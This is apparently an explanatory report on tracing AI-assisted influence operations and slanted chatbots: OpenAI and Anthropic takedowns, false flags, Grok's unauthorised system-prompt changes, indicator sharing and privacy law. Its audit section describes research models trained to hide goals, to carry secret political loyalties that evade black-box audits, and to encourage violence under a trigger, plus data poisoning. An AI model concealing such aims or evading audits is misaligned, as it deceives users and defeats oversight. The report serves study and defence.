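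A front can reduce the problem by using far fewer accounts. "Bogus Bylines" had seven authors, which makes only 21 possible pairs, compared with nearly 20,000 in a network of 200 accounts. Seven writers who send articles to different editors don't have to post the same links or post in the same minute, so researchers would have almost nothing to analyse with the statistical methods they use on large networks. The editors supplied the audience, and one outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers.

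The operation's other branch was much easier to connect because its accounts promoted one another, leaving public links that the invented journalists could avoid. Its operators generated batches of English and Persian comments on the war. The comments OpenAI found typically drew only single- or double-digit likes, replies and views, many of them from the operation's own accounts.

OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years. It finds that operations that place material in real media tend to reach more people than those that rely on fake accounts. If that pattern holds generally, the operations with the most reach may leave the fewest accounts for researchers to study using public data.

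The AI developer can sometimes connect operations that look separate to outsiders. OpenAI's *Iranian influence nexus* (2025) describes five ChatGPT accounts that produced a small number of tweets and articles for two known operations, the International Union of Virtual Media and another that Microsoft calls Storm-2035. One organisation might run both, but a freelancer or a contractor with two clients would leave the same records. The overlap is therefore better evidence of shared labour than of a shared sponsor.

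### Mia Clark's employees

The Social Research Center hid its operators behind real people. It claimed to study Latin America's Indian communities and the region's ties with India. An invented person, "Mia Clark", appeared to be in charge. The Russians used her name to hire local researchers, pay their salaries and direct their work, according to Lautman in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*. OpenAI found more than 60 articles from the centre, many of them original research.

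This arrangement defeats most of the tests that expose a fake. The researchers lived in Latin America, wrote their own work and had ordinary careers behind them. If asked whether they worked for Russia, they would have sincerely said no. OpenAI thinks they acted in good faith, and it considers the centre the most complex front it has disrupted. The method is older than ChatGPT. In 2020, people linked to the Internet Research Agency ran a supposedly independent news outlet, which OpenAI compares to the centre.

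Mia Clark was the weak point, because someone had to do her job. The operators' reports covered salaries and decisions about hiring and firing. OpenAI's investigators concluded from these reports that the Russians probably controlled the centre, rather than just working for it or monitoring it, according to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI*, a Bulgarian article based on NBC's reporting. A spy inside a genuine institute might have written about its research, but would be less likely to decide who worked there.

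The salaries could also help identify the sponsor. Each employee was presumably paid from an account that somebody opened, and a bank or payment company may be able to trace the money back. No such trail is public. OpenAI gave information to the relevant authorities, who, unlike OpenAI, have the power to ask for financial records.

### Was it Politology?

OpenAI did not name an organisation behind "Dark Clark", but it suggested a possible connection to Politology, the former Wagner influence network. Two kinds of evidence point that way. The operators asked ChatGPT about Politology much more often than about any other Russian organisation. They also claimed credit for acts that others had already linked to Politology, including a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought expensive Cartier collars for his dogs, and graffiti against him in Buenos Aires.

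Repeated questions about an organisation show interest in it. Politology employees might have wanted to know how much the press had discovered, particularly after journalists published the organisation's leaked papers in February 2026. A competitor, a former employee or a team that had just inherited some of its work would also have had reasons to ask.

The operators' dishonesty weakens their claims of credit as evidence. CNA reports that they asked ChatGPT to find incidents in the target countries for which they could take credit, even if they had not been involved. Such a group might well have taken Politology's work from the news and presented it as its own. The claims are therefore consistent with either a branch of Politology or a group that was copying from it.

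Another reason for caution is that OpenAI announced no match between "Dark Clark" and the ChatGPT accounts it had already connected to a Politology coordinator in the Central African Republic. All Eyes on Wagner had helped the company find those accounts, so it presumably had their records to compare. The two teams could have worked in separate offices, and OpenAI could be withholding what it knows, but a shared device or payment card would have been an obvious thing to mention. A connection to Politology is plausible, perhaps more likely than not, but far from established.

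### Which of their claims were true?

The operators took credit for other people's work, so each claim needs evidence from outside their reports. When they drafted a forged document or audio script in ChatGPT and it later circulated, OpenAI had direct evidence of their involvement. When they described an event and the press had covered something similar, the match proves only that they knew about it. When they claimed a success after asking the model for suitable incidents, the claim is almost no evidence that they were responsible.

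Their most ambitious claim was that in May 2026 they had used a false email address, in the name of Lima's regional education office, to tell schools in Peru to hold events about Ukraine. The emails asked schools to mention Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. The Peruvian newspaper Extra confirmed that one such event took place. After the story reached Poland, a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who expressed support for Bandera from entering the country.

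The event is hard to explain as a coincidence, since Peruvian schools have no obvious reason to commemorate Bandera. The operators also reported that schools had sent them photographs. Unpublished photographs would be excellent evidence that the operators had contacted the schools, but so far the public has only the operators' claim.

*Від фальшивих листів до аудіофейків*, from the Ukrainian news site Главком, lists further claims that OpenAI could partly match to public events. In Ecuador, the operators said they had used another false email address to persuade schools to hold a ceremony of loyalty to President Daniel Noboa and Erik Prince, the founder of the American security company Blackwater. Ecuadorian media reported a matching episode, and the education ministry issued a denial. In Bolivia, a supposed water company employee warned in a fake recording of a state of emergency and a cut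 in La Paz's water supply, which the Bolivian government denied.

The official denials confirm that the stories were circulating and that governments took them seriously, but not who started them. Their origin also matters for the Category Five rating, because someone has to decide which events belong to the operation before using the Breakout Scale to measure its reach. If the operators only took credit for the events in Peru, the Polish politician's response should not count towards their score, although the rating did not depend on Peru alone.

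The operators of "Bogus Bylines" also used a misleading calculation in their internal reports to make the social media comments look more effective. OpenAI thought the activity was consistent with a commercial firm running a campaign for hire, but could not identify the firm or a client. A contractor might inflate its figures to get its contract renewed, but a government employee might do the same to get promoted, so the inflated figures add little support for the commercial explanation.

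### Operations built to look like someone else's

A false flag is an operation built to look like someone else's work. The Peruvian emails are an example, if the operators' account is accurate. A reader in Poland would have seen a real school holding a real event about Bandera and might easily have blamed Ukrainians for promoting him. The operators needed to forge only the instruction that led to the event. An investigator who started from the event would have had to find the email and ask the education office whether it had sent it.

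The best-known American case predates chatbots. In December 2017, Alabama held a special US Senate election between Doug Jones, a Democrat, and Roy Moore, a Republican. Two months earlier, Moore's Twitter account had gained thousands of followers, many with profiles in Russian, and news outlets asked whether Russia was supporting him.

A year later, The New York Times reported on an internal document from a small group of Democratic technology specialists who had spent about $100,000 on an experiment in the race. The document described "an elaborate 'false flag' operation" to plant the idea that a Russian botnet (a network of automated accounts) was promoting Moore. One participant, Jonathon Morgan, headed the company New Knowledge, which had just helped write a report for the Senate Intelligence Committee on Russia's real interference in 2016.

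The Russian profiles were poor evidence of a Russian sponsor because anyone could buy such followers, and a sponsor trying to hide would have been foolish to choose them. Professionals who study influence operations also know which clues journalists will notice. The decisive evidence was an internal report, as with "Dark Clark".

But an internal report can be wrong here too. Morgan told the newspaper that he did not remember the botnet claim and that others had written the document. The group may have bought the followers, or someone may have seen the headlines about them and claimed credit for them in the report. The document is good evidence that Americans imitated Russian methods in the race, but weaker evidence that they were responsible for the followers.

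### When anyone can copy the style

Running a false flag operation used to require people who could write like the group they were imitating. A chatbot can now imitate a known operation's slogans, tone and usual arguments from a few examples, and reports that expose influence operations supply those examples. Stamos worried about copied methods in 2018, but imitation now takes much less effort.

Behavioural evidence can greatly strengthen an attribution. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain contractor runs a new network. The network has a distinctive style that appears in 80% of the contractor's campaigns and 2% of everyone else's. The style is 40 times as likely if the contractor is responsible, so the probability rises from 10% to about 82%.

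Now suppose that the contractor behaves as before, but one in five other operators copies its style and shows it as often as the contractor does. The style then appears in 17.6% of other operators' campaigns instead of 2%, so it is only about 4.5 times as likely to appear in a campaign by the contractor as in one by another operator. Finding the style in a campaign now raises the probability that the contractor is responsible from 10% to about 34%.

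These numbers are invented, and nobody has good figures for how often operators copy one another. Still, the example shows why investigators should give less weight to a trait once it has been easy to copy for some time. Unpublished traits are stronger evidence, as are traits that require access, such as a place on CopyCop's visitor counter.

Copying also helps the group being copied. Once imitation is common, a contractor caught using its usual style can plausibly blame an imitator, which was harder when the style was difficult to reproduce.

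### Attributions that went too far

Attribution can go wrong even without deliberate deception. In November 2024 the far-right outsider Călin Georgescu won the first round of Romania's presidential election after a surge of support on TikTok. Declassified Romanian documents described one paid influencer campaign that had helped him as similar to an earlier Russian campaign in Ukraine, and the Constitutional Court annulled the vote. Two weeks later the Romanian news site Snoop reported that tax officials had traced the money for that campaign to the National Liberal Party, which belonged to the governing coalition and had its own candidate in the race.

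The party acknowledged hiring the marketing firm but denied meaning to help Georgescu. The methods may well have resembled Russia's, but marketers commonly give influencers scripts, and Snoop traced the money to Bucharest. Its finding concerned one campaign and did not rule out Russian support for Georgescu by other means.

Errors that came to light in 2025 and 2026 include the Israeli government's listing of a real man in Gaza as a fake, and unsupported claims that several states had coordinated their operations on Twitter. Outsiders could check both, but they can seldom discover that an attribution is wrong when an AI developer bases it on private login records.

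More often, careful findings lose their caveats as others repeat them. The AFP story in The Straits Times presents OpenAI's report as showing how "state actors" can exploit AI, although OpenAI thought the Iranian activity looked commercial and identified no state client. The introduction to Дубровский's Radio Svoboda article, *“Темная Кларк” Кремля. Как ИИ помогает России влиять на Западное полушарие*, says that Russia's special services created Mia Clark, although OpenAI had named no Russian agency. Either description may turn out to be right, but the published evidence does not yet support it.

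Politicians can make the same unsupported inference about people who are not part of any operation. In May 2026 the US interior secretary, Doug Burgum, said that hostility to data-centre construction was not "organic" and could in some cases be linked to foreign money. The next month OpenAI exposed "Data Center Bandwagon", an operation in which a Chinese team posted comments about electricity bills. This is evidence that somebody in China wanted to encourage the opposition, but not that the Americans who complain about their bills are fake or that China pays them.

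## How could a slanted AI system be traced to an insider or an owner?

A sponsor that can change the answers of a chatbot people already use doesn't need fake accounts. The company that runs the chatbot delivers the slant itself, so investigators have no invented journalists or rented servers to trace. The culprit could be an employee acting alone, the company's leadership, or a government pressuring either of them. Some of these suspects control most of the evidence, because it is inside the company.

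The best-documented incidents involve Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which also replies to posts on X.

### An unauthorised change

In February 2025, users discovered that someone had changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions given to a chatbot. The change briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee who had come from OpenAI made the change without approval, as Nolan reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025). xAI reversed the change.

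On 14 May, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, into unrelated conversations. One person asked about a picture of a dog and got a long reply about killings of white farmers, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Musk had repeatedly promoted the same claim.

xAI announced that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the bot on X. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", in the company's words, which IT-Online quotes. The person had got around xAI's review process, but xAI did not disclose who it was, as Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* notes. The company promised to publish its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, to stop employees from changing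 them without a review, and to have a team watch Grok's answers around the clock.

xAI's explanation is partly credible. The company had little to gain from admitting that an insider could do this, and the replies started and stopped abruptly, which is consistent with a prompt change. But by calling the change "unauthorized", xAI also cleared its leadership, and outsiders had no evidence for that beyond the company's own statement.

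The other public clues are weak. Musk's interest in the subject gives him a motive, but an employee who shared his views or wanted to please him would have the same one. The change was made early in the morning in California, but that was around midday in Johannesburg, and a programmer can schedule a change in advance. Several of Grok's replies mentioned instructions to treat the genocide as real. Chatbots sometimes repeat their prompts accurately and sometimes invent them, and even an accurate copy would not show who wrote the instructions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* points out that Grok often contradicted Musk on immigration and transgender issues. That could mean he left the chatbot alone, but it could also have given him a reason to interfere.

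Babuschkin wrote of the February incident that the employee had thought the change "would help" and had not asked anyone. The programmer Simon Willison reproduces the post in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. If Babuschkin's account is true, the leadership gave no order, but the employee may have guessed what it would like. Healey's spectrum for states separates "state-encouraged" from "state-ordered" attacks, and investigators of a company need a similar distinction.

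### What the published prompts left out

Publishing an AI system's prompts lets outsiders see which words changed, but not who asked for the change or whether the system uses the published text.

Two months later, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X and praised Hitler. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI blamed a code update that it made at about 11 p.m. on 7 July and left live for 16 hours. The update had restored old instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Willison found that this text did not appear anywhere in the prompt history xAI had published. xAI was uploading its prompts by hand, so the omission could as easily have been an oversight as concealment.

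A company can also change a chatbot without editing the prompt. The Decoder cites tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer described Musk and Trump as major sources of misinformation, although xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. Further training or ordinary variation between answers could have caused the difference.

Musk wrote on 12 July that he had "spent several hours trying to solve this with the system prompt", in a post quoted by Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. The post is good evidence that the owner worked on the prompt himself that month. It makes his involvement in earlier changes more plausible but is not evidence that he made them.

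In the same week, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched X for Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. In *Grok* (2025), Willison says he bought a subscription and reproduced this on his first attempt, with a question about Israel and Palestine. He also quotes xAI's explanation that the model had no opinion of its own but could identify xAI as its maker, so it searched for the views of xAI or Musk to align itself with them. Outsiders could confirm the searches but not the reason for them. If xAI was right, a chatbot can favour its owner's views without anyone having instructed it to.

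Some incidents probably involve no insider. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Grok falsely accused Musk and called for an assassination, and that its replies attributed this to a "prompt-injection glitch". In a prompt injection, outsiders write text that the model mistakes for instructions. Grok's explanation of its own behavior is poor evidence, but xAI's leadership is very unlikely to have ordered those replies.

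*WhatsApp's Hidden AI Instructions Told Chatbot Not to Mention Privacy Complaints* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports a more comparable case, in which the instructions protected a company's commercial interests. Such an instruction points to someone who could edit the prompt and to a company that benefits, but it doesn't show whether a product manager, a lawyer or an executive wanted it there.

### The records that would separate the suspects

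In all of these cases, the most useful evidence would be records from before and during the change. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report on protecting AI systems from secret modification, recommend that developers require several people to approve each new deployment. Their logs should record who approved it, what tests they ran and how they intended the model to behave. Developers should also keep training data in storage that nobody can quietly edit, with a record of where each item came from and every later alteration. Banerjee and Aarne want these records for security, but the same records would help with attribution:

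| Record | An employee acting alone | The leadership | A government pressing the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change log | The employee's account made the edit | Probably also an employee's account | Probably also an employee's account |
| Access records | The employee used a permission outside their normal work, or borrowed one | The employee had normal access, or a senior manager granted an exception | As for the leadership |
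| Approvals | Missing or forged | Present, or waived by somebody senior | Present, perhaps justified as legal compliance |
| Training-data history | One person added examples without a documented purpose | A team commissioned the examples, with a budget and written guidelines | The same, soon after contact with officials |
| Internal messages | No request from above, and perhaps attempts to hide the change | A request before the change | Contact with officials before the request |

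An investigator would ask for the change log first, but it is the least useful evidence for telling an insider from an owner, because executives rarely edit prompts themselves. A missing approval is also ambiguous, since neither an executive's spoken order nor an employee's private decision leaves paperwork. Messages sent before the change are the best evidence, and later ones are weaker because by then everyone knows that somebody may read them.

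The company holds nearly all of these records, but a few copies may exist elsewhere. Some developers buy training examples from outside suppliers, and a supplier would have its own copy of the order, the guidelines and the invoice. A dismissed employee may have kept messages, and a government has its own file of letters to the company.

### Why a company is a weak witness against itself

xAI announced the result of what it called a thorough investigation within two days of the May incident. It may well have been correct, since finding the account that made an edit can take minutes. But the people who decided what to publish worked for one of the suspects, and blaming a lone employee was the least damaging conclusion available to them. xAI released no log, named no one and did not say whether the person had acted on anybody's request. When Reuters' *X investigating “racist and offensive” posts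 generated by Grok AI chatbot* (2026) relayed a report of another inquiry that March, the investigator was again a company that Musk controlled.

Banerjee and Aarne explain that executives are harder to investigate than other insiders because they can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review. They cite Volkswagen's emissions fraud, Theranos and Enron as precedents. Junior engineers are also a risk, because they work directly on training and attract less attention. An internal inquiry that blames somebody powerful is therefore more convincing than one that blames somebody who has already left. Independent reviewers with access to the original logs could make either finding more credible.

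If a government is the suspect, its own evaluators have the same conflict of interest. FAI's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from an American think tank, notes that the bodies that could test advanced models for the US government are all in the executive branch. That branch also buys the models, grants export licences for chips and enforces competition law. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four AI companies worth up to $200 million each. FAI wants Congress to set up an evaluator that does not answer to the president.

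FAI also argues that a company in this position may not need an order, because it learns to anticipate what the government prefers. An investigator would then find no letter or phone call. If an official did call, the executive might ask an engineer to soften the answers about an election without mentioning the official. The engineer's records would then identify only the executive, just as a contractor's staff may not know who hired the contractor.

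Government pressure is easier to document when it is public. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed that steering a chatbot towards "undisclosed ideological objectives" might count as consumer fraud. The New Republic's *Trusting Chatbots With Our Ballots (at the Worst Possible Moment)*, an opinion piece, objects that the Trump administration would decide what "ideological" means. If a company changed its model after such a proposal, the timing alone would not show whether it had obeyed the government, anticipated its demands or ignored it.

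### Can an audit find a hidden aim?

A slant may also come from training, in which case no prompt will reveal it. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a secret loyalty as an undisclosed tendency, deliberately given to a model, to advance a specific actor's interests. Researchers plant such tendencies in models to test whether auditors can find them.

In March 2025 Anthropic published an experiment in which one group trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this aim. Four other teams tried to discover the aim, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Those three had access to the training data and to the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The fourth could only ask the model questions, and it failed. Most outside auditors are in the same position as the fourth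 team, according to FAI.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test than the four-team contest. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and each taught not to confess. An AI agent investigated every model repeatedly and submitted ten guesses each time. When the agent could only converse with the model, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations. The best additional tool, which had the model continue many different pieces of text, raised this to 58%. Tools for examining the model's internal workings helped much less, which complicates the lesson of the earlier experiment. The success rate also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, averaging 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. Even a successful investigation could include nine wrong guesses, which would matter a great deal if each guess were used to accuse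 someone.

A loyalty that appears only in rare circumstances is harder to find. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to favour one politician. If a user already held extreme views and was considering violence that would help this politician, the models encouraged it. They did so about 70% of the time in tests designed to trigger the loyalty, and at most once in 100 conversations involving other politicians. Otherwise, the models behaved normally.

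Auditors tried five questioning techniques, and none exposed the model's loyalty to a politician until the auditors knew which politician to ask about, even if they knew what triggered it. Once they had the name, the best technique succeeded 17% of the time. Trying every name would take 100,000 conversations if there were 100 politicians, 50 possible triggers and 20 conversations for each combination.

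Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another model rate 100 random training conversations for how worrying they were. When an eighth of the data was poisoned, five of the seven worst-rated conversations came from the poisoned part. These are small numbers, and Banerjee and Aarne describe newer poisoning methods that get past even a checker that has information about how the attack works.

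### From the beneficiary to the author

An audit may find a hidden loyalty in a model without showing who put it there. One of the hidden behaviours in *AuditBench* was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An auditor who found it and looked for whoever stood to gain would have blamed Russia, but AI safety researchers, some of them at Anthropic, had planted it. A rival could run a similar false-flag operation by planting a loyalty to a politician or company in order to discredit them.

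The audit may not identify the right beneficiary. When Lamerton and Roger trained a model to be loyal to one politician but left out the examples that taught it to ignore others, it also became loyal to some politicians with similar politics. An investigator might have reported a bias towards a party, or named the wrong member of it.

Training data is a better way to find the person responsible, because somebody had to add the poisoned examples. Anyone can put malicious documents on the public internet for a developer to collect, and Banerjee and Aarne report that 250 were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of various sizes. But the examples used in later stages of training are mostly private, so tampering with them usually requires inside access, although outsiders can also influence a model through the ratings that users give its answers. If the poisoned examples are in a private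 collection, its edit history may lead to an account, and the investigator can then look for approvals and messages.

### Slants that nobody inside ordered

Before looking for a culprit, investigators need to rule out ordinary causes, such as the user's earlier conversations with the system. Princeton CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an experiment with 160 American users in the last days before the November midterms. They asked the same questions with ChatGPT's memory of their earlier conversations switched on and off. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The effect is small and the analysis preliminary, but it means one person's screenshot may partly reflect that person's history. User history can't explain the May 2025 replies, because many users got them on the same day.

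Bias in training data tends to affect several companies' models at once. Meta's Oversight Board asked ten commercial models for political criticism, such as pamphlets and limericks, and found them more likely to refuse when the target was a restrictive government. Claude would write a pamphlet against Trump or King Charles but not against China's leader, according to AP's *AI Chatbots at Risk of Spreading Government Restrictions on Speech* (2026). The board could not determine the cause, but suggested biases in the training data or companies' caution about legal risks. Both are more plausible than an insider at every company. Caution would be a decision by a company's leadership, and internal policies should record it. If the training data is biased, a government that censors its own press may have shaped it years earlier without contacting an AI company.

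Outsiders can also publish material for chatbots to find. NewsGuard tested seven chatbots before the midterms, and 48.2% of their 168 answers cited at least one partisan site that resembled a local newspaper. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that only one answer identified such a site as partisan. These sites might have been written for human readers, so the citations don't show that anyone was targeting chatbots. Clock Tower X's contract with Israel is clearer evidence of intent because it named chatbots as a target.

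Investigators can test whether an AI system's slant comes from websites it finds through search by asking the same questions with web search switched off. If the slant disappears, the sites are the likely source, and their domains, servers and payments may lead to an owner. If it remains, the sites could still be responsible, because the developer may already have included them in its training data.

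## What do AI developers, platforms and governments share with each other?

Suppose an AI developer finds the Norland marketing firm's prompts. It can see that people in the capital asked for comments against the gas terminal, but not which accounts posted them. The developer sends some of the comments to a social media platform, which finds the two hundred accounts and a phone number that several of them share. Sudland's intelligence service might then learn who owns the phone and who pays that person. None of the three could have traced the prompts to the energy ministry without the others.

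### Storm-2035, from Microsoft to Meta

The best-documented lead of this kind began with a report that Microsoft published on 9 August 2024. According to FDD (2024), a Washington think tank, the report covered several Iranian attempts to influence American voters, including a network Microsoft called Storm-2035. A week later OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts connected to the network and said Microsoft's information had helped its investigation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024) describes users who wrote long articles for five websites and short comments for a dozen X accounts and one Instagram account. OpenAI published the five domain names and shared its findings with government, campaign and industry contacts.

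According to OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024), Meta then confirmed that the Instagram account was connected to an Iranian network it had removed in December 2022. Microsoft had already found some of the websites, but only OpenAI could see that the same users were also writing the social media comments, and only Meta could connect the Instagram account to the older network.

OpenAI told the government what it had found, but nobody has published what officials did with the information, and none of the three companies publicly identified an Iranian organisation. Governments can sometimes identify individuals. In a separate hacking case, Newsday reported that an FBI investigation led to the indictment of three Iranian operatives for breaking into Donald Trump's campaign.

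The operators were reading the reports too. One asked ChatGPT for an article claiming that Microsoft's exposure proved Iranian cyber operations were more impactful than Russia's or China's. By June 2025, people OpenAI considered likely to be the same operators were back, prompting in Persian and posting only on X. They seemed to be trying harder to keep their different lines of work separate. Mixing them had earlier let OpenAI connect the websites to the comments, so the operators may have learned from the published account. But a new team with a narrower assignment would have looked much the same.

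### What Meta's tip added to "No Bell"

The "No Bell" investigation into a user who wrote articles for African news sites started with a private lead from Meta. OpenAI has not disclosed what the lead contained. The operation is named after an article proposing Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize. The user told ChatGPT that the article was meant to antagonise Trump's team.

The Facebook pages had administrators in Russia and Ukraine, the manager gave instructions in Russian, and the photograph of "Dr Manuel Godsin", an apparently invented academic, was of a St Petersburg student. Each of these clues was weak, but OpenAI could see one user producing material for both the Facebook pages and the news sites that carried Godsin's byline, so the clues all concerned the same operation. Together they make a Russian-speaking team, probably in Russia, much more likely than any of them would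 alone.

OpenAI's records also explained why a news site in Ghana had published a garbled sentence about a ceasefire. The ChatGPT version contained a long dash, which somebody had evidently deleted to hide the use of AI.

Meta banned the pages, which posed as outlets in countries including South Africa, Ghana, Kenya and Angola. OpenAI also found references to pages aimed at Zambia and Namibia that had already been removed. These findings were useful to both companies, but neither company named the manager's employer.

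### One operator, two developers

AI developers need each other's information because a banned operator can open an account with a competitor. OpenAI's *Operation “A2Z”* (2024) describes a network of about 150 accounts on X and Facebook, and probably more, that often praised the government of Azerbaijan. It also promoted the United Arab Emirates as a place to invest and took different sides in different countries' politics. OpenAI thought this mixture might mean that a commercial business ran the network.

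OpenAI banned the operators in early June 2024 and shared information with other companies. The accounts then stopped posting through the European, British and French elections. OpenAI attributes this to the network's heavy dependence on its models, but the platforms may also have acted on the shared information, and the published account does not separate the two effects. Some accounts resumed posting in late August, and a few of their new posts seemed to be AI-generated, though not by OpenAI's models.

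Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a business that used Claude to run more than 100 accounts on two platforms for clients in several countries. Claude wrote the comments and decided whether each account should like, share, answer or ignore a post. Anthropic considered the clients' messages consistent with state-affiliated campaigns but did not confirm that any state was involved.

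In October 2025 OpenAI announced that the actor Anthropic had reported was the same as "A2Z", and thanked Anthropic for reporting that was detailed enough to make the connection. OpenAI did not say which details matched. The resemblances visible to outsiders would fit many firms, so readers have to trust OpenAI's comparison. OpenAI also did not identify the model behind the August posts, so the operators may have moved to Claude after OpenAI banned them or used both services all along. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has named a client.

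### What they pass on, and how

Investigators usually exchange "indicators", which are details that another organisation can look for in its own records.

| Indicator | What the recipient can do with it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Email address, phone number or account name | Look for an exact match among its own users | Operators can register new ones |
| Domain or server address | Find accounts that link to the site or connect through the server | Unrelated customers may share a server |
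| Sample of generated text | Search posts for the same words | Operators can reword it, and genuine users may copy it |
| Description of methods | Build a detector for similar behaviour | Innocent users may behave the same way, and rivals can copy the method |

Two hacking cases that OpenAI reported in October 2025 show that some types of indicator are stronger evidence for attribution than others. In the first, the email address behind a ChatGPT account was reportedly the one hackers had used to send fraudulent messages that other security companies had already written about. This is a strong link because two groups seldom share a mailbox. In the second, some Korean-language accounts resembled a suspected North Korean campaign in their language, time zones and subjects. OpenAI called this consistent with what others believed about North Korean hackers but said it could not make the attribution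 independently.

In September 2026, Anthropic published the domains and X accounts of a network of about 70 false news sites that it traced to the French agency LKM, along with the identifier of the installation that ran all the sites. The identifier is unusually useful because the hosting company could presumably use it to look up the customer. In the Bangladeshi case, Anthropic could not identify all the channels that had published the operator's videos, so it passed indicators to the video and social media platforms, which can search their own uploads.

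Investigators at different companies contact each other directly, as Meta did with OpenAI over "No Bell" and "Uncle Spam". They also pick up leads from published reports. OpenAI opened its 2024 investigation of the Russian "Stop News" operation after reviewing indicators in one of Meta's quarterly threat reports. A published report reaches small companies and independent researchers who have no contacts at Meta, but it also shows the operators what gave them away. Investigators can avoid that by sending a private tip, which can also include personal data.

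### A common vocabulary

Teams that share their findings may describe the same behaviour differently. For example, one might write "comment spam" and another "flooding". DISARM (Disinformation Analysis and Risk Management) is a free catalogue that gives each technique a standard name and number, and groups techniques under broader tactics. An analyst in Paris who records technique T0049, flooding the information space, can search for other countries' cases with the same number without knowing what words their analysts would have used.

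Each number labels a method, so a Russian contractor and a Turkish one that both flood comment sections get the same label. Labels can help with attribution when a rare combination of methods recurs, but only if analysts apply them consistently. Assigning them is slow because analysts have to read thousands of posts.

Tseng, Fernandez Toledano and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic Operationalization of DISARM for FIMI Investigation on Social Media*, tried to automate much of it with Claude Opus 4.5. They used two datasets in which other investigators had already identified the inauthentic accounts. One contained posts on X about the Chinese dissident Guo Wengui, from 617 accounts in Chinese state-backed operations and 157 ordinary accounts. The other contained almost 600,000 comments posted on Moldovan Telegram channels before the 2025 election by 30,297 accounts, 584 of them pro-Russian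 bots.

After a first look at each collection, the AI ran 14 rounds of investigation. In each round it chose a DISARM technique, predicted what the data would look like if somebody had used it, and wrote database queries to check. It then reduced its findings to at most three claims that could be tested separately, such as "accounts created in August 2018 belong to the operation".

A claim passed if it stated a clear threshold, the result was statistically significant, and the odds of belonging to the operation were at least three times as high for accounts that fitted the claim as for other accounts (an odds ratio of at least 3). A technique passed if at least one of its claims passed.

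| Collection | Claims that passed | Techniques that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Moldovan comments on Telegram | 16 of 42 | 9 of 14 |
| Chinese posts on X | 8 of 42 | 5 of 14 |
| Both | 24 of 84 | 14 of 28 |

The most practical result was the discovery of more than 30 bot-like Telegram accounts that human investigators had missed. Tseng and colleagues report that 15 rounds cost $11.40 and took about 35 minutes of model time. At that price, the method can be useful even if many of its claims are wrong, provided somebody checks them.

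The pass rates are limited evidence about labelling. The test measured whether a claim helped to separate operation accounts from ordinary ones, not whether an expert would have chosen the same DISARM technique. It also relied on knowing in advance which accounts belonged to the operations, and investigators of a new operation do not have that information. The best clue in the Chinese collection, a burst of accounts created in August 2018, was right 97% of the time, but about 80% of the accounts in that collection belonged to the operations anyway.

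The AI also missed pairs of accounts that repeatedly shared the same posts within minutes, a pattern that is among the most useful signs of coordination. Tseng and colleagues warn that such behavioural signals cannot distinguish one bot farm from another, even when the two work for opposing sides. The system could help agencies compare cases, but would do little to help them identify a sponsor.

### What the law allows

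Privacy law limits what companies can share, particularly users' prompts. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars communications providers from voluntarily disclosing the contents of users' messages to anyone. Providers may give basic account records to other companies, but can usually give them to the government only in response to a legal demand or in an emergency. Where the act applies, a company can therefore share an operator's email address with a competitor more easily than with the FBI. It is less settled how far the act covers chatbot conversations, since Congress wrote it with services such as email in mind.

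In the EU, an email or IP address that identifies a person is personal data, and a company needs a legal ground for sharing it. Preventing fraud or abuse can be a legal ground. Information about political opinions has extra protection, which complicates sharing an investigator's file on a suspicious account because the file consists largely of political posts. If the company shares the file and the suspicion is wrong, it has disclosed a citizen's political opinions.

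Governments risk exposing their sources when they share their best evidence. An official who tells Meta that a ministry paid for an account may reveal that somebody is reading the ministry's messages. The official can instead share only the account's name, and Meta can check its own records for suspicious logins. But Meta can't confirm the payment that way, and it has to decide how far to trust an official who won't explain the tip.

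Tips can also lead analysts to count the same evidence more than once. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that Norland's ministry runs some accounts, and then learns of a tip that is five times as likely to exist if the ministry is responsible as if it is not. The probability rises to about 36%. If a platform, an AI developer and a newspaper each repeat the tip and the analyst mistakenly treats them as three independent sources, the estimate rises to about 93%. Investigators who receive a tip should record where it came from and keep it separate from what they found themselves.

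### The argument over government tips

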